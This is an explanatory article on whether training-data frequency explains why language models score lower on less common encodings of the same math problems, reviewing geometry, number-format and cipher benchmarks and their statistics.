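# Does training data explain why language models do worse on less common problem encodings?

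## Problem encodings and training corpora

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People now use such models to solve mathematical problems, and most mathematical problems have several equivalent forms. Take the area of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. A textbook could ask for it in any of these ways:

- In Euclidean prose: "A right triangle has legs of length 5 and 12. Find its area."
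- In coordinates: "Find the area of the triangle with vertices A(0, 0), B(5, 0) and C(0, 12)."
- In vector notation, with *i* and *j* as perpendicular vectors of length 1: "In triangle ABC, AB = 5*i* and AC = 12*j*. Find the area."

The triangle's area is 30 in every encoding. In the prose version, it is ½ × 5 × 12. In vector notation, the usual method is to take the cross product of the two sides, a third vector whose length (here 60) equals the area of the parallelogram they span, and halve that length. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the source of the triangle, reports that models that get the prose version right frequently make algebraic errors in the vector version. A common explanation is that the models' training data contained less vector geometry than prose geometry. This is plausible, but people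 often offer it without having counted how much of either the data contains.

### What an encoding is

An encoding is one way of writing a problem, such as prose, coordinates, vector notation or computer code. Changing the encoding leaves the problem's content (its objects, quantities, relations and the thing to find) and its answer unchanged. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist for rewriting problems in this way. A legal rewrite keeps every entity, quantity, unit, relation and assumption, neither adds nor drops a constraint, and keeps the same goal. It has the same set of correct answers, in the same type, precision and format. It also reveals no part of the solution. For example, a vector version of the triangle problem that mentioned a cross product of length 60 would fail, because the solver would only have to halve that number. The checklist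 allows the solution method to change, so two legal encodings can differ in how much work they take to solve.

Problems outside geometry can also be encoded in different ways. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same school algebra problems as stories, as equations in words, and as equations in symbols. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrites quantities in word problems, changing ¾ of a litre to 0.75 litres, or 2 metres to 200 centimetres.

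A problem's wording can change while its encoding stays the same, as with "Find its area" and "What area does it enclose?" In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) estimate sentence frequencies from online sources and argue that users should prefer the more frequent sentence when prompting a model. But a rare sentence can occur in a very common encoding, so their result does not carry over directly to encodings such as coordinates and vectors.

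The required answer format is also separate from the encoding, and confusing the two can make a gap appear where none exists. Atta-Duncan asked models for a final line with a number and a unit but didn't list the number formats the grading program could read. The program accepted 8.23e3 but not 8.23 × 10³. When problems used scientific notation, many answers with the right value failed for that reason alone, and most of the apparent collapse in accuracy disappeared once Atta-Duncan normalized the notation and graded again. Another weakness remained after regrading, in the model Mistral Small 4, which scored 98.0 percent on a set of problems in their original units and 69.9 percent on the same problems after an exact unit conversion. This drop of 28.1 percentage points is a true encoding gap, which is a difference in one model's accuracy between two encodings of the same problems.

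### How a model learns from text

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or symbols. Different models split text differently. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows that GPT-4o splits the number 922,436.38 into five tokens (922, a comma, 436, a period and 38), while Gemini 2.5 Pro splits it into ten, one for each character. Changing a problem's notation changes the tokens a model processes, even when the mathematics stays the same.

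The main training objective is next-token prediction, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) defines as predicting the next token in a piece of text from the tokens before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable in that context, and repeats this process trillions of times.

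The text used in this first and longest stage is called the pretraining corpus. Most developers say little about theirs, but the Allen Institute for AI published all the data used to train its Olmo 3 models. The pretraining corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76.1 percent of it is ordinary web pages, 13.6 percent academic PDFs, 6.89 percent computer code, 2.56 percent web pages chosen for their mathematics, and 0.86 percent papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics.

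The developers partly chose these shares, so how often something appears in training can differ considerably from how often it appears on the web. Mathematical web pages made up under 0.4 percent of the text the developers had collected, and they raised that share by using each page more than four times on average. A shorter midtraining stage followed, on 100 billion tokens, of which about 19 percent was synthetic mathematics.

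Post-training then uses instructions, worked solutions and rewards to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions. In this stage, Olmo 3 learned by imitating example answers, by comparing pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and earns a reward when a program can confirm the result. Developers seldom publish their post-training data, which is a problem because it may contain a lot of mathematics in a few favoured formats.

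The breakdown of the Olmo corpus is by type of source and doesn't show how much of the geometry is in vectors. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, describes each stored document as a pair, made up of its content and the process that produced the version on disk. Two corpora can then have identical shares of every topic and still differ in notation, and Freeburg reports that no dataset card (the document that describes a corpus) records the difference. Freeburg measured headings and list markers rather than formulas, but the point also applies to mathematics, because software that extracts text from a web page can keep, alter or destroy the formulas. Ettinger and colleagues chose their mathematical sources partly because those sources preserve notation.

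Uneven training data can leave a model with uneven skill because every adjustment to the model comes from some piece of text. A pattern that recurs in millions of documents therefore produces far more adjustments than a rare one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue from this that a model doing mathematics is still a statistical next-word predictor put to an unusual use. They predicted that its accuracy would depend on how probable the task, the input and the answer are, even when the correct answer doesn't depend on probability.

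However, a model could learn to turn vectors into lengths and then reuse what it had learned from prose, in which case a modest amount of vector text might be enough. Experiments are needed to test whether skill follows the data as closely as the argument implies.

### The frequency hypothesis

The frequency hypothesis is the claim that an encoding gap arises because one encoding was rarer than the other in the training data. Applied to the triangle, this means that the training data contained less vector geometry than prose geometry, and that this shortage is why accuracy is lower. Counting could establish the first part but not the second. If the second part is true, training the same model again with more vector geometry and no other changes should shrink the gap.

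A count alone would not show that an encoding's rarity causes low accuracy, because confounders could affect both. For example, schools generally teach vectors later than prose geometry, possibly because vector methods are harder to carry out. Later teaching could make vector text scarcer, and the difficulty could make models less accurate. Rarity and low accuracy would then occur together even if neither caused the other.

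An encoding can make up a small share of the training data and still appear very often. LaTeX papers are under 1 percent of the Olmo 3 corpus, but that is still about 51 billion tokens. The hypothesis, as people usually state it, doesn't include a threshold below which skill should suffer.

### Four things that can be frequent

Much of the evidence cited for the hypothesis is about the frequency of something other than an encoding. In the triangle problem, at least four things could be common or rare: the numbers 5 and 12, the task of finding an area, the vector notation, and this particular exercise.

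The most dramatic result concerns how often terms and numbers appear in the training data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models trained on the Pile, an open corpus, on arithmetic and unit conversion. In some cases accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on problems with the most frequent tenth of terms than on problems with the least frequent tenth. This correlation cannot by itself explain why a model fails on the vector version of the triangle problem, because the numbers are 5 and 12 in every version.

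McCoy and colleagues, the standard reference for tasks, compared common and rare variants of the same procedure. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common in internet text than one that shifts by 12, and GPT-4 decoded a sample sentence correctly with a shift of 13 but not with a shift of 12. On Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42 percent with the most common set of rules and 23 percent with a rare set. The variants in each pair are about equally difficult, which makes them close to two encodings of one problem. But shifting the same letters by 12 and by 13 produces different text, so the variants have different correct answers, while two encodings of one problem always have the same answer.

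The effect also depends on more than how often an encoding appears in training corpora. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), reports that OpenAI's o1 reached 100 percent accuracy on the common variant of an acronym task and 99.9 percent on the rare one. On ciphers with less predictable answers, o1 was still more accurate on the common variant.

Fewer studies count the encodings themselves. Reddy and colleagues counted the ways numbers are punctuated in samples of 500,000 documents from each of four corpora. Among the numbers that fitted only one format, about 63 percent followed the American and British convention (922,436.38) and under 7 percent followed the one common in continental Europe and Latin America (922.436,38). Both formats express the same quantity, so these percentages measure encoding frequency in the strict sense.

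Research on factual recall has a method for counting how often an encoding occurs separately from how often its content does. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts how often a corpus mentions a person or thing under any name, and separately how often each written form of the name occurs. The equivalent for geometry would be one count of problems about triangle areas in any encoding and another of those stated in vectors.

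Finally, a particular problem may be in the training data, word for word or nearly so. This is called contamination, and it matters for tests because a model can then recall an answer without working it out. Experimenters can control the amount of contamination directly. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models pretrained on corpora with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The example triangle may also be in the training data. Its third side is 13, which makes it one of the few right triangles with small whole-number sides, and textbooks use it often.

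The four counts are not independent, because each extra copy of a prose problem also raises the counts for its numbers, task and encoding. A study therefore has to hold three of them steady before it can show much about the fourth.

### An explanation without a count

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university mathematics, is typical of how the hypothesis appears in print. It tested eight models on 1,500 new multiple-choice questions covering linear algebra, optimization, vector calculus, probability and Python programming. Scores ranged from 82.5 to 99.1 percent on probability and from 67.0 to 83.5 percent on vector calculus. The paper suggests that models do better on probability and Python probably because these topics are well represented in pretraining corpora, but it does not include any corpus counts. It attributes the weak results in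 vector calculus instead to long symbolic work, in which models get signs and partial derivatives wrong.

High scores are thus attributed to coverage and low ones to effort, though neither was measured. Some of the Python results fit the coverage explanation poorly. Python was the worst of the five topics for two of the smaller models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, while the five largest or proprietary models all scored above 90 percent on it. Small models may benefit less from the same coverage, but that explanation depends on model size as well as frequency. In any case, the comparison is between topics with different questions, so even a perfect count of the corpora would not make it evidence about encodings.

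Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, come closer to answering the question because they varied the encoding and kept the content the same. They gave models descriptions of software tools in either JSON, the usual data format, or TOON, a newer and more compact one. On part of one benchmark, Mistral-Small-24B scored 89 percent with JSON and 53 percent with TOON. They suggest limited exposure to TOON in pretraining as a reason, and the format is so new that it was probably rare in the training data. But on another benchmark the same model scored 13 points higher with TOON than with JSON, even though its exposure to TOON was the same. Rarity may well have contributed to the drop, but some other factor must also have affected the results.

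The frequency hypothesis has three main alternatives, and more than one of the four explanations could help explain the same performance gap. First, some encodings may require more work per problem, as the vector version of the triangle does, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Second, models may remember particular problems and their answers, and those problems may appear mostly in one encoding. Third, a model may have the skill a problem needs but fail to apply it when the encoding is unfamiliar.

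## How large the accuracy gaps between encodings are

The triangle example comes from GeoRepEval, a benchmark that Jawandhia and colleagues released in April 2026 to measure how accuracy changes when only the encoding of a geometry problem changes. The eleven models they tested averaged about 7 percentage points lower in vector notation than in Euclidean prose. The largest gap was about 14 points, and one model had almost no gap.

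### How the geometry benchmark works

The benchmark has 158 problems based on three series of Indian school mathematics textbooks. The problems ask for lengths, areas, volumes, ratios or angles, and each has an exact answer. Google's Gemini Pro model wrote versions of each problem in prose, coordinates and vectors, and a panel of mathematics experts checked that the three versions were equivalent. The team revised or removed problems that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary number.

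Machine-written variants need this kind of check. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) tested whether models still accept a true theorem after GPT-4o rewords it. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 rewordings that changed a logical connective and found that 7 were wrong, because GPT-4o had written "if and only if" where the theorem holds in only one direction. The benchmark counts a model's correct rejection of such a sentence as an error. Jawandhia and colleagues do not report how many variants their panel had to correct.

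The models received each prompt once, with no worked examples and with random sampling turned off. They had to answer in JSON with exactly two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the final number. The number could be written as an expression such as 3/2 or 2*sqrt(5), but without words or units. The models were told that breaking any rule would make the answer wrong.

A program compared the answers with the key, but it rejected 1/2 where the key had 0.5 and could not read expressions such as arccos(1/sqrt(3)). People therefore reviewed roughly 15 to 20 percent of the 5,214 answers.

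### What the models scored

The table gives results, in percent, for seven of the eleven models. The last column is the share of problems each model solved in all three encodings.

| Model | Prose | Coordinates | Vectors | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 | 78 | 72 | 66.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 56 | 45 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 54 | 49 | 46.2 |
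| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 | 21 | 23 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29 | 27 | 28 | 14.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 21 | 14 | 13 | 4.4 |

Prose was the best encoding for nine of the eleven models, and coordinates were slightly better for the other two. Vectors were usually the worst, but Qwen 2.5 lost 11 points going from prose to coordinates and 9 going from prose to vectors, and both Gemma models also did slightly worse on coordinates than on vectors. A general weakness with vectors therefore can't fully explain the gaps.

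Jawandhia and colleagues call the figure in the last column Invariance@3. For Claude Haiku, it comes from these counts:

| Encodings in which Claude Haiku was right | Problems |
|---|---|
| All three | 63 |
| Prose and coordinates | 11 |
| Prose and vectors | 6 |
| Coordinates and vectors | 2 |
| Prose only | 14 |
| Coordinates only | 6 |
| Vectors only | 2 |
| None | 53 |

Claude Haiku solved 94 of the 157 problems in prose (63 + 11 + 6 + 14), an accuracy of 0.60. It failed at least one other version of 31 of those 94 and solved every version of the other 63, so Invariance@3 is 63/157, or 0.401.

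A low Invariance@3 score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is extremely sensitive to encoding, because the score also falls whenever accuracy falls. It can never be higher than the model's accuracy in its weakest encoding. LLaMA scored 0.044, but it solved only 21 of 158 problems in vectors, so its score could not have been above 0.133. It solved seven problems in all three encodings, whereas it would have solved fewer than one if its successes in the three encodings had been unrelated.

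Thomas and Thomas found the same difficulty with their own all-versions-correct score, which ranged from 50 to 82 percent across nine models. They calculated that ordinary differences in accuracy, compounded over about six rewordings per theorem, would have produced an even wider range. They therefore also used a conditional measure, which is how often a model fails on at least one rewording of a theorem that it gets right in the standard wording.

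A similar calculation from the GeoRepEval counts shows that GPT-OSS failed in vectors on 9 percent of the problems it solved in prose, GPT-5.2 on 16 percent, Claude Haiku on 27 percent and LLaMA on 67 percent. LLaMA is still the least stable of the four by this measure, but some of its instability doesn't favor either encoding, since it also failed in prose on 10 of the 21 problems it solved in vectors.

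Some of this instability may come from wording rather than encoding. Thomas and Thomas reworded 43 theorems that every model in the study had judged correctly in standard form. At least one rewording changed Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 41.9 percent of these theorems, compared with 4.7 percent for DeepSeek V3. Most of those rewordings didn't change the notation. GeoRepEval has only one version of each problem per encoding, so it can't separate the effect of vector notation from the effect of Gemini Pro's wording.

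### How firm the gap is

Every model attempted the same problems in each encoding, so the right test is a paired one, which compares a model's results on the same problem across encodings. Claude Haiku was right in both prose and vectors, or wrong in both, on 128 of its 157 problems. Those problems give no evidence about which encoding is easier. Of the other 29, it solved 25 only in prose and 4 only in vectors. The gap is the difference between these two counts, 21 problems out of 157, or 13.4 percentage points.

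McNemar's test asks how often a split this uneven would happen by chance. If the encoding made no difference, each of the 29 problems would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. A split of 25 to 4 or worse, in either direction, would then occur about once in 10,000 times. The test statistic, with the usual correction for small counts, is:

(|25 − 4| − 1)² / (25 + 4) = 400/29 ≈ 13.8

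The same test gives a p-value below 0.05 for six of the eleven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral 7B. LLaMA, with a split of 22 to 10, is just above the threshold at 0.050. GPT-OSS, GPT-5.1 and the two Gemma models have higher p-values. Gemma 2's result changed on 21 problems, but these split 11 to 10, so its gap was only one problem.

Probably fewer than six of these results are firm. With eleven tests, one or two could cross the significance threshold by chance, and Jawandhia and colleagues report no correction for this. Under the Holm correction, a standard method that requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, only the results for Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant.

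But all eleven models did better in prose than in vectors. In total, they solved a problem only in prose 209 times and only in vectors 81 times. Their results aren't independent, because they were all given the same problems, and a few badly matched variants could have skewed many of the results at once. Even so, it would be surprising if the whole pattern were noise. The size of any one model's gap is much less certain. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 20 points for Claude Haiku and from about 2 to 12 for GPT-5.2.

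The paper also reports a regression that estimates the effect of encoding after adjusting for prompt length and symbol density. The effect is significant in eight models, which makes it less likely that length and symbol density explain the whole gap. But vector prompts inherently tend to have more symbols, so the adjustment can't fully separate the effect of encoding from that of symbol density. The paper does not give the size of the remaining effects, so the regression is little help in estimating how large the gap is.

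Jawandhia and colleagues' claim that the confidence intervals for prose and vectors don't overlap for four models, including GPT-OSS, also looks too strong. GPT-OSS solved 121 of 158 problems in prose and 114 in vectors, and ordinary 95 percent intervals around those figures overlap widely. The paper's own paired test gives a p-value of 0.118 for the difference.

The near-zero gap for Gemma 2 is also weak evidence that some models are unaffected by encoding. Gemma 2 gave validly formatted responses for only 110 of the 158 problems, and the evaluation dropped the rest. If formatting failures were more common in one encoding, dropping those problems could have hidden a gap.

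### Hard problems in everyday language

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) made a similar comparison in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, using three NP-hard problems, for which no known method always finds the best solution quickly as the problem grows. In graph colouring, the goal is to use the fewest colours such that no two connected points share one. In the knapsack problem, it is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and in the travelling salesman problem, it is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

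Each problem has a textbook version and three everyday versions, and each of these four has an inverted counterpart. In one everyday version of graph colouring, a teacher has to divide students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. This renames the objects, so it changes slightly more than the encoding, but it keeps the relations between them and the best solution.

The inverted versions change much more. Suppose a network has four points and the connections 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. The best colouring gives one colour to points 1 and 2 and another to points 3 and 4. The inverted version forbids *unconnected* points from sharing a colour, and to keep the solution the same, it also replaces the connections with the missing ones: 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The difficulty is identical for an ideal solver, but the model reads a different rule and different data. In the inverted knapsack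 problem, the answer also changes and becomes the items that the original solution leaves behind. An inverted version is therefore a different task of matched difficulty, like a cipher with a shift of 12 instead of 13.

The distinction matters because the most dramatic results come from inversion. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the best solution, in percent, when the prompt included an example solved step by step:

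| Problem | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| Knapsack | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Travelling salesman | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2 to 9 points on the everyday versions here, close to the range in geometry, and by 59 points when graph colouring was inverted. Overlooking the changed rule explains little of that 59-point drop, since on average only about 10 percent of GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been the best answers under the textbook rule.

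Everyday wording had a much larger effect when the models had to write a program that passes the problem to a specialized solver. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 56.0 percent on the textbook version of graph colouring to 12.2 percent on the everyday versions, and from 86.0 to 48.9 percent on the travelling salesman problem. But Llama 3.1 70B's success rate on the same graph colouring task rose from 14.0 to 34.7 percent. The size and even the direction of a gap can depend on what the model has to produce.

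DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved every textbook graph colouring problem in the main set and 97.1 percent of the everyday ones. On the travelling salesman problem, it solved 34.7 percent of the textbook versions and 22.7 percent of the everyday ones. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of the model's failures from when it worked without the solver and found that in 93 it had run out of space before settling on an answer, so part of this gap may reflect how long the model reasoned.

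### Number formats and scoring

Geometry problems and their everyday equivalents differ in many ways at once, whereas Atta-Duncan changed only the form of the quantities in short word problems. The study generated 3,600 problems and tested each of five changes on 1,000 of them: decimals to fractions, decimals to percentages, digits to words, ordinary numbers to scientific notation, and one unit to another. It ran them on five systems, two of which were the same Qwen model at different compression levels.

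After Atta-Duncan corrected the grading, seven of the 25 comparisons showed a loss of more than 3 points that remained significant under the Holm correction. Fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points in the three Qwen systems and by about 9 in Mistral Small 4. Scientific notation lowered it by about 10 and 11 points in the two larger Qwen systems. Writing "twelve" for 12 changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points in any system.

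The largest loss was Mistral's 28 points on converted units. In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each and needs the total in metres. Mistral correctly multiplied to get 3,630 centimetres but then answered "3630 meters". Of its 301 wrong answers on converted units, 265 were off by an exact power of ten. The wrong answers were concentrated in two of the four problem types, where accuracy was 44 and 61 percent, compared with 98 and 93.5 percent on the other two. The 28-point loss therefore depends heavily on the mix of problems.

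Before the correction, scientific notation had looked far worse than unit conversion, because the grading program rejected answers such as 8.23 × 10³. The table shows accuracy on problems in scientific notation, in percent, under both gradings:

| System | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5 | 99.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, more compressed | 14.5 | 90.2 |
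| Qwen3.5 9B, less compressed | 22.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 34.7 | 98.5 |

GPT-OSS went from an encoding gap of 98 points to one of less than 1. The model's answers were the same in both cases.

The larger Qwen model's remaining losses may also be partly due to the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Scientific notation made this model's answers longer, and it hit the limit on 85 problems in one system and 110 in the other. Without those problems, accuracy was 98.6 and 99.6 percent. The excluded problems may have been harder, so a higher limit might not have produced quite the same accuracy, but much of the loss seems to have come from unfinished answers.

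GeoRepEval could have the same kind of error. Its grading program could not parse inverse cosines, which arise naturally when finding an angle with vectors, so it may have wrongly rejected more answers in the vector versions. The manual review should have caught many of these errors, but the paper doesn't report corrections by encoding.

Something other than geometry also seems to have held the scores down. GPT-5.2 solved only 56 percent of these school problems in prose, 21 points below the much smaller GPT-OSS. On about 35 percent of the problems, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all three encodings and was marked wrong each time. It may have misread those problems consistently, or the answer key or format rules may have been at fault. Claude Haiku's score on the prose versions rose from 60 to 94 percent under the study's convert-then-solve prompt, even though prose needs no conversion.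 Scoring faults that affect all three encodings equally would make the models look weaker than they are without creating a gap, but would leave fewer problems on which a gap could show.

The same caution applies to the school algebra study, *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, which tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It describes the accuracy gaps as modest. It also marks any answer with an explanation or a malformed expression as wrong, so the gaps may partly reflect differences in how well the models followed the format.

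### LaTeX and formal proofs

Some changes of notation make almost no difference to accuracy. *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested ten small models on 1,306 questions from a high-school physics textbook, once with the formulas in LaTeX and once in plain text. No model's accuracy differed by more than about 2.2 points between the two versions. Six models did slightly better with plain text and four with LaTeX. The most accurate model, Qwen 3 1.7B, scored 84.7 percent with LaTeX and 86.1 percent with plain text.

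Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, so a strict grading program could not have hidden a gap. But many of the textbook's questions are conceptual, and a question with no formula is identical in both versions, so the true effect on questions full of formulas could be larger than the average. Still, the result is evidence against any general claim that models do worse whenever notation changes. A solver can use the same method with LaTeX and plain text, but often needs different methods for prose and vectors.

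Formal proofs are at the other extreme. *TaoBench* (2026) gives theorem-proving models the same mathematics in two styles. One uses definitions from MathLib, a large shared library of computer-checked mathematics, and the other builds its definitions from scratch. On one theorem about induction, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B produced 64 valid proofs in 128 attempts in the MathLib style and none in the other. This theorem is a single example, chosen for illustration. The MathLib style also gives the model ready-made results to use in a proof, so the two styles differ in the available tools as well as the notation. On a theorem about limits, a smaller prover produced 2 valid proofs in 128 attempts without MathLib and none with it, a difference that could easily be luck.

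### Newer models

No published study appears to have measured an encoding gap on the strongest public models of late 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The newest models in GeoRepEval are at least a generation behind them, so the same gaps may not exist in the current models.

The closest recent evidence on mathematics is a November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which tested models as recent as GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They rewrote 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming, for example by listing subgoals or by reducing a story problem to the relations it describes. The models solved an average of 56.0 percent of the problems as originally stated. The average rose to 83.6 percent when a problem counted as solved if the model succeeded on either the original or any of the rewrites.

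That difference of 27.6 points comes from choosing the best version of each problem after seeing the results, so it is not an encoding gap. A model with several chances will do better even if the versions are equally hard. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7 percent of the original problems in one attempt and 54.8 percent when it had six attempts at the same text. Rewriting does seem to help beyond the extra chances, since GPT-4o-mini solved 76.0 percent with six versions that included the study's structured rewrites, but only 60.3 percent with the original and five free paraphrases. But a user has to choose a version in advance. When GPT-4o chose which new problems to rewrite and how, without guidance from earlier results, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by an average of 5.6 points.

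The newer models in the study still benefited from the choice of version, though less than the weaker ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 21.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B gained 37.5. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) tests more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same logical constraints stated both formally and in scientific prose. It has only 48 cases, so each is worth about 2 points, and a gap typical in geometry would be three or four cases.

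## The view that models are worse at encodings they saw less often

Jawandhia and colleagues offer the frequency hypothesis as one of four possible explanations for the low vector scores in their geometry benchmark. They argue that web pages and textbooks probably contain less vector geometry than Euclidean and coordinate geometry, because schools usually teach vectors later. They call this explanation speculative because the developers of the models they tested have not documented the training data.

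The reported scores only partly fit this explanation. If prose and coordinates are both common in training data, models should do about equally well on them and worse on vectors. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show this pattern. Compared with prose, they each lost 2 points on coordinates but 7 and 13 points, respectively, on vectors. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost about as much on coordinates as on vectors. Coordinates may have been rarer in those two models' training data, but without the data this is a guess.

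The better evidence comes from other tasks, where researchers could count how often something appears in a public corpus, or at least tell which of two tasks is more common. Most of these studies counted something other than encodings.

### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its training corpus, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each whole number appears in it. They asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", pairing about 100 first numbers with every second number from 1 to 50, and calculated the average accuracy for each first number. Their main measure is the performance gap:

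Δ = (accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers) − (accuracy on the least frequent tenth)

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9 percent of the multiplication questions correctly, and the gap in accuracy between more and less frequent numbers was 77.6 points. For addition, its accuracy was 88.2 percent and the gap was 16.8 points. Multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between 23 and 24. The less frequent numbers still appeared millions of times, so if frequency is the cause, it continues to matter after a model has seen a number that often.

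But small and round numbers tend to be common in text, and they are also easy to multiply. Multiplying by 10, for example, only requires adding a zero. The most frequent tenth contains only about ten numbers, so a few easy ones could account for much of the gap. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and warn that confounders may remain.

Their tests on units of time show that rarity doesn't have to cause failures if the procedure is easy enough. With 16 solved examples, GPT-J converted minutes to seconds correctly 58.4 percent of the time, and its accuracy was 82.7 points higher on common pairings of number and unit than on rare ones. It converted decades to years with 100 percent accuracy. Some of those pairings were also rarer than others, but the model only had to add a zero.

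One of the study's variations comes close to changing the encoding. It replaced "times" and "plus" with the symbol #, so the model had to work out the operation from the examples. With 16 examples, accuracy fell from 40.9 to 11.0 percent on multiplication and from 88.6 to 26.2 percent on addition. Text that uses # for addition must be very rare, so the drop fits the frequency hypothesis. However, the question no longer states the operation, which makes it harder as well as less familiar. The study's counts also cover only numbers and units, not encodings.

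Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the multiplication test on models of different sizes that had all read the same text in the same order. They saved copies of each model during training and counted only the numbers it had read up to that point. The table shows the performance gap, in points, with four solved examples in the prompt:

| Training completed | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
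|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 27% | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 45% | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a marked change after 45 percent of training, when the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a correlation between frequency and accuracy. The gaps in the table seem to grow more gradually, since the largest model's gap was already 47 points by then. The smallest models probably have small gaps because they can barely do the arithmetic, even with common numbers.

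This design rules out differences in training data as the reason large models have larger gaps than small ones. It doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty, because common numbers are often easy. The proportions of common and rare numbers in the data probably changed little during training, yet the largest model's accuracy gap grew from 13 to 76 points. The model may have learned the easy or common multiplications first and not yet learned the others when training ended. If so, a given difference in the frequency of numbers, which this study also measured, doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in accuracy.

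Some evidence suggests that the order in which models learn skills doesn't depend closely on the mix of training data. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, including one trained mostly for natural language and another trained on a mixture with much more code. Skills appeared in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean the same order). Copying came first and multistep arithmetic came late, and tasks that combined two skills usually came after the separate skills. This suggests that difficulty affects the order, but the same skills could be common in the different corpora, so the result doesn't rule out frequency as an explanation.

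### Why familiar text should be easier

McCoy and colleagues give separate reasons why a model's accuracy should depend on the probability of the task, the output and the input, even when the task has only one correct answer, as decoding a cipher does. Task probability should matter because a model has more examples of common tasks to learn from.

For the probability of the output, they use Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given an input, and this probability is proportional to a product:

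P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how probable the answer is as a piece of text. If a model had learned a cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and the second factor would make no difference. But real models learn ciphers only approximately. Suppose a model gives the right word a fit of 0.6 and a wrong word a fit of 0.1, but the wrong word is ten times as probable in that position. The products are then in the ratio 0.6 to 1, so the model ranks the wrong word higher.

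In one test, the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 changed the invented name to "Annabeth" and "Copyright" to "Prophetic". McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem that training pushes a model to solve, but they don't claim that models carry it out.

They expected the probability of the input to matter less than that of the output. A model has probably seen the enciphered form of "time" more often than that of "emit", but this only helps when the task depends on knowing the particular input. Their results fit this expectation. When GPT-4 decoded sentences from a cipher with a shift of 13, it got 51 percent right if the answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent if it was improbable. When it encoded sentences in the same cipher, it got 21 percent right for probable inputs and 11 percent for improbable ones. GPT-3.5 showed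 no significant effect of input probability when encoding.

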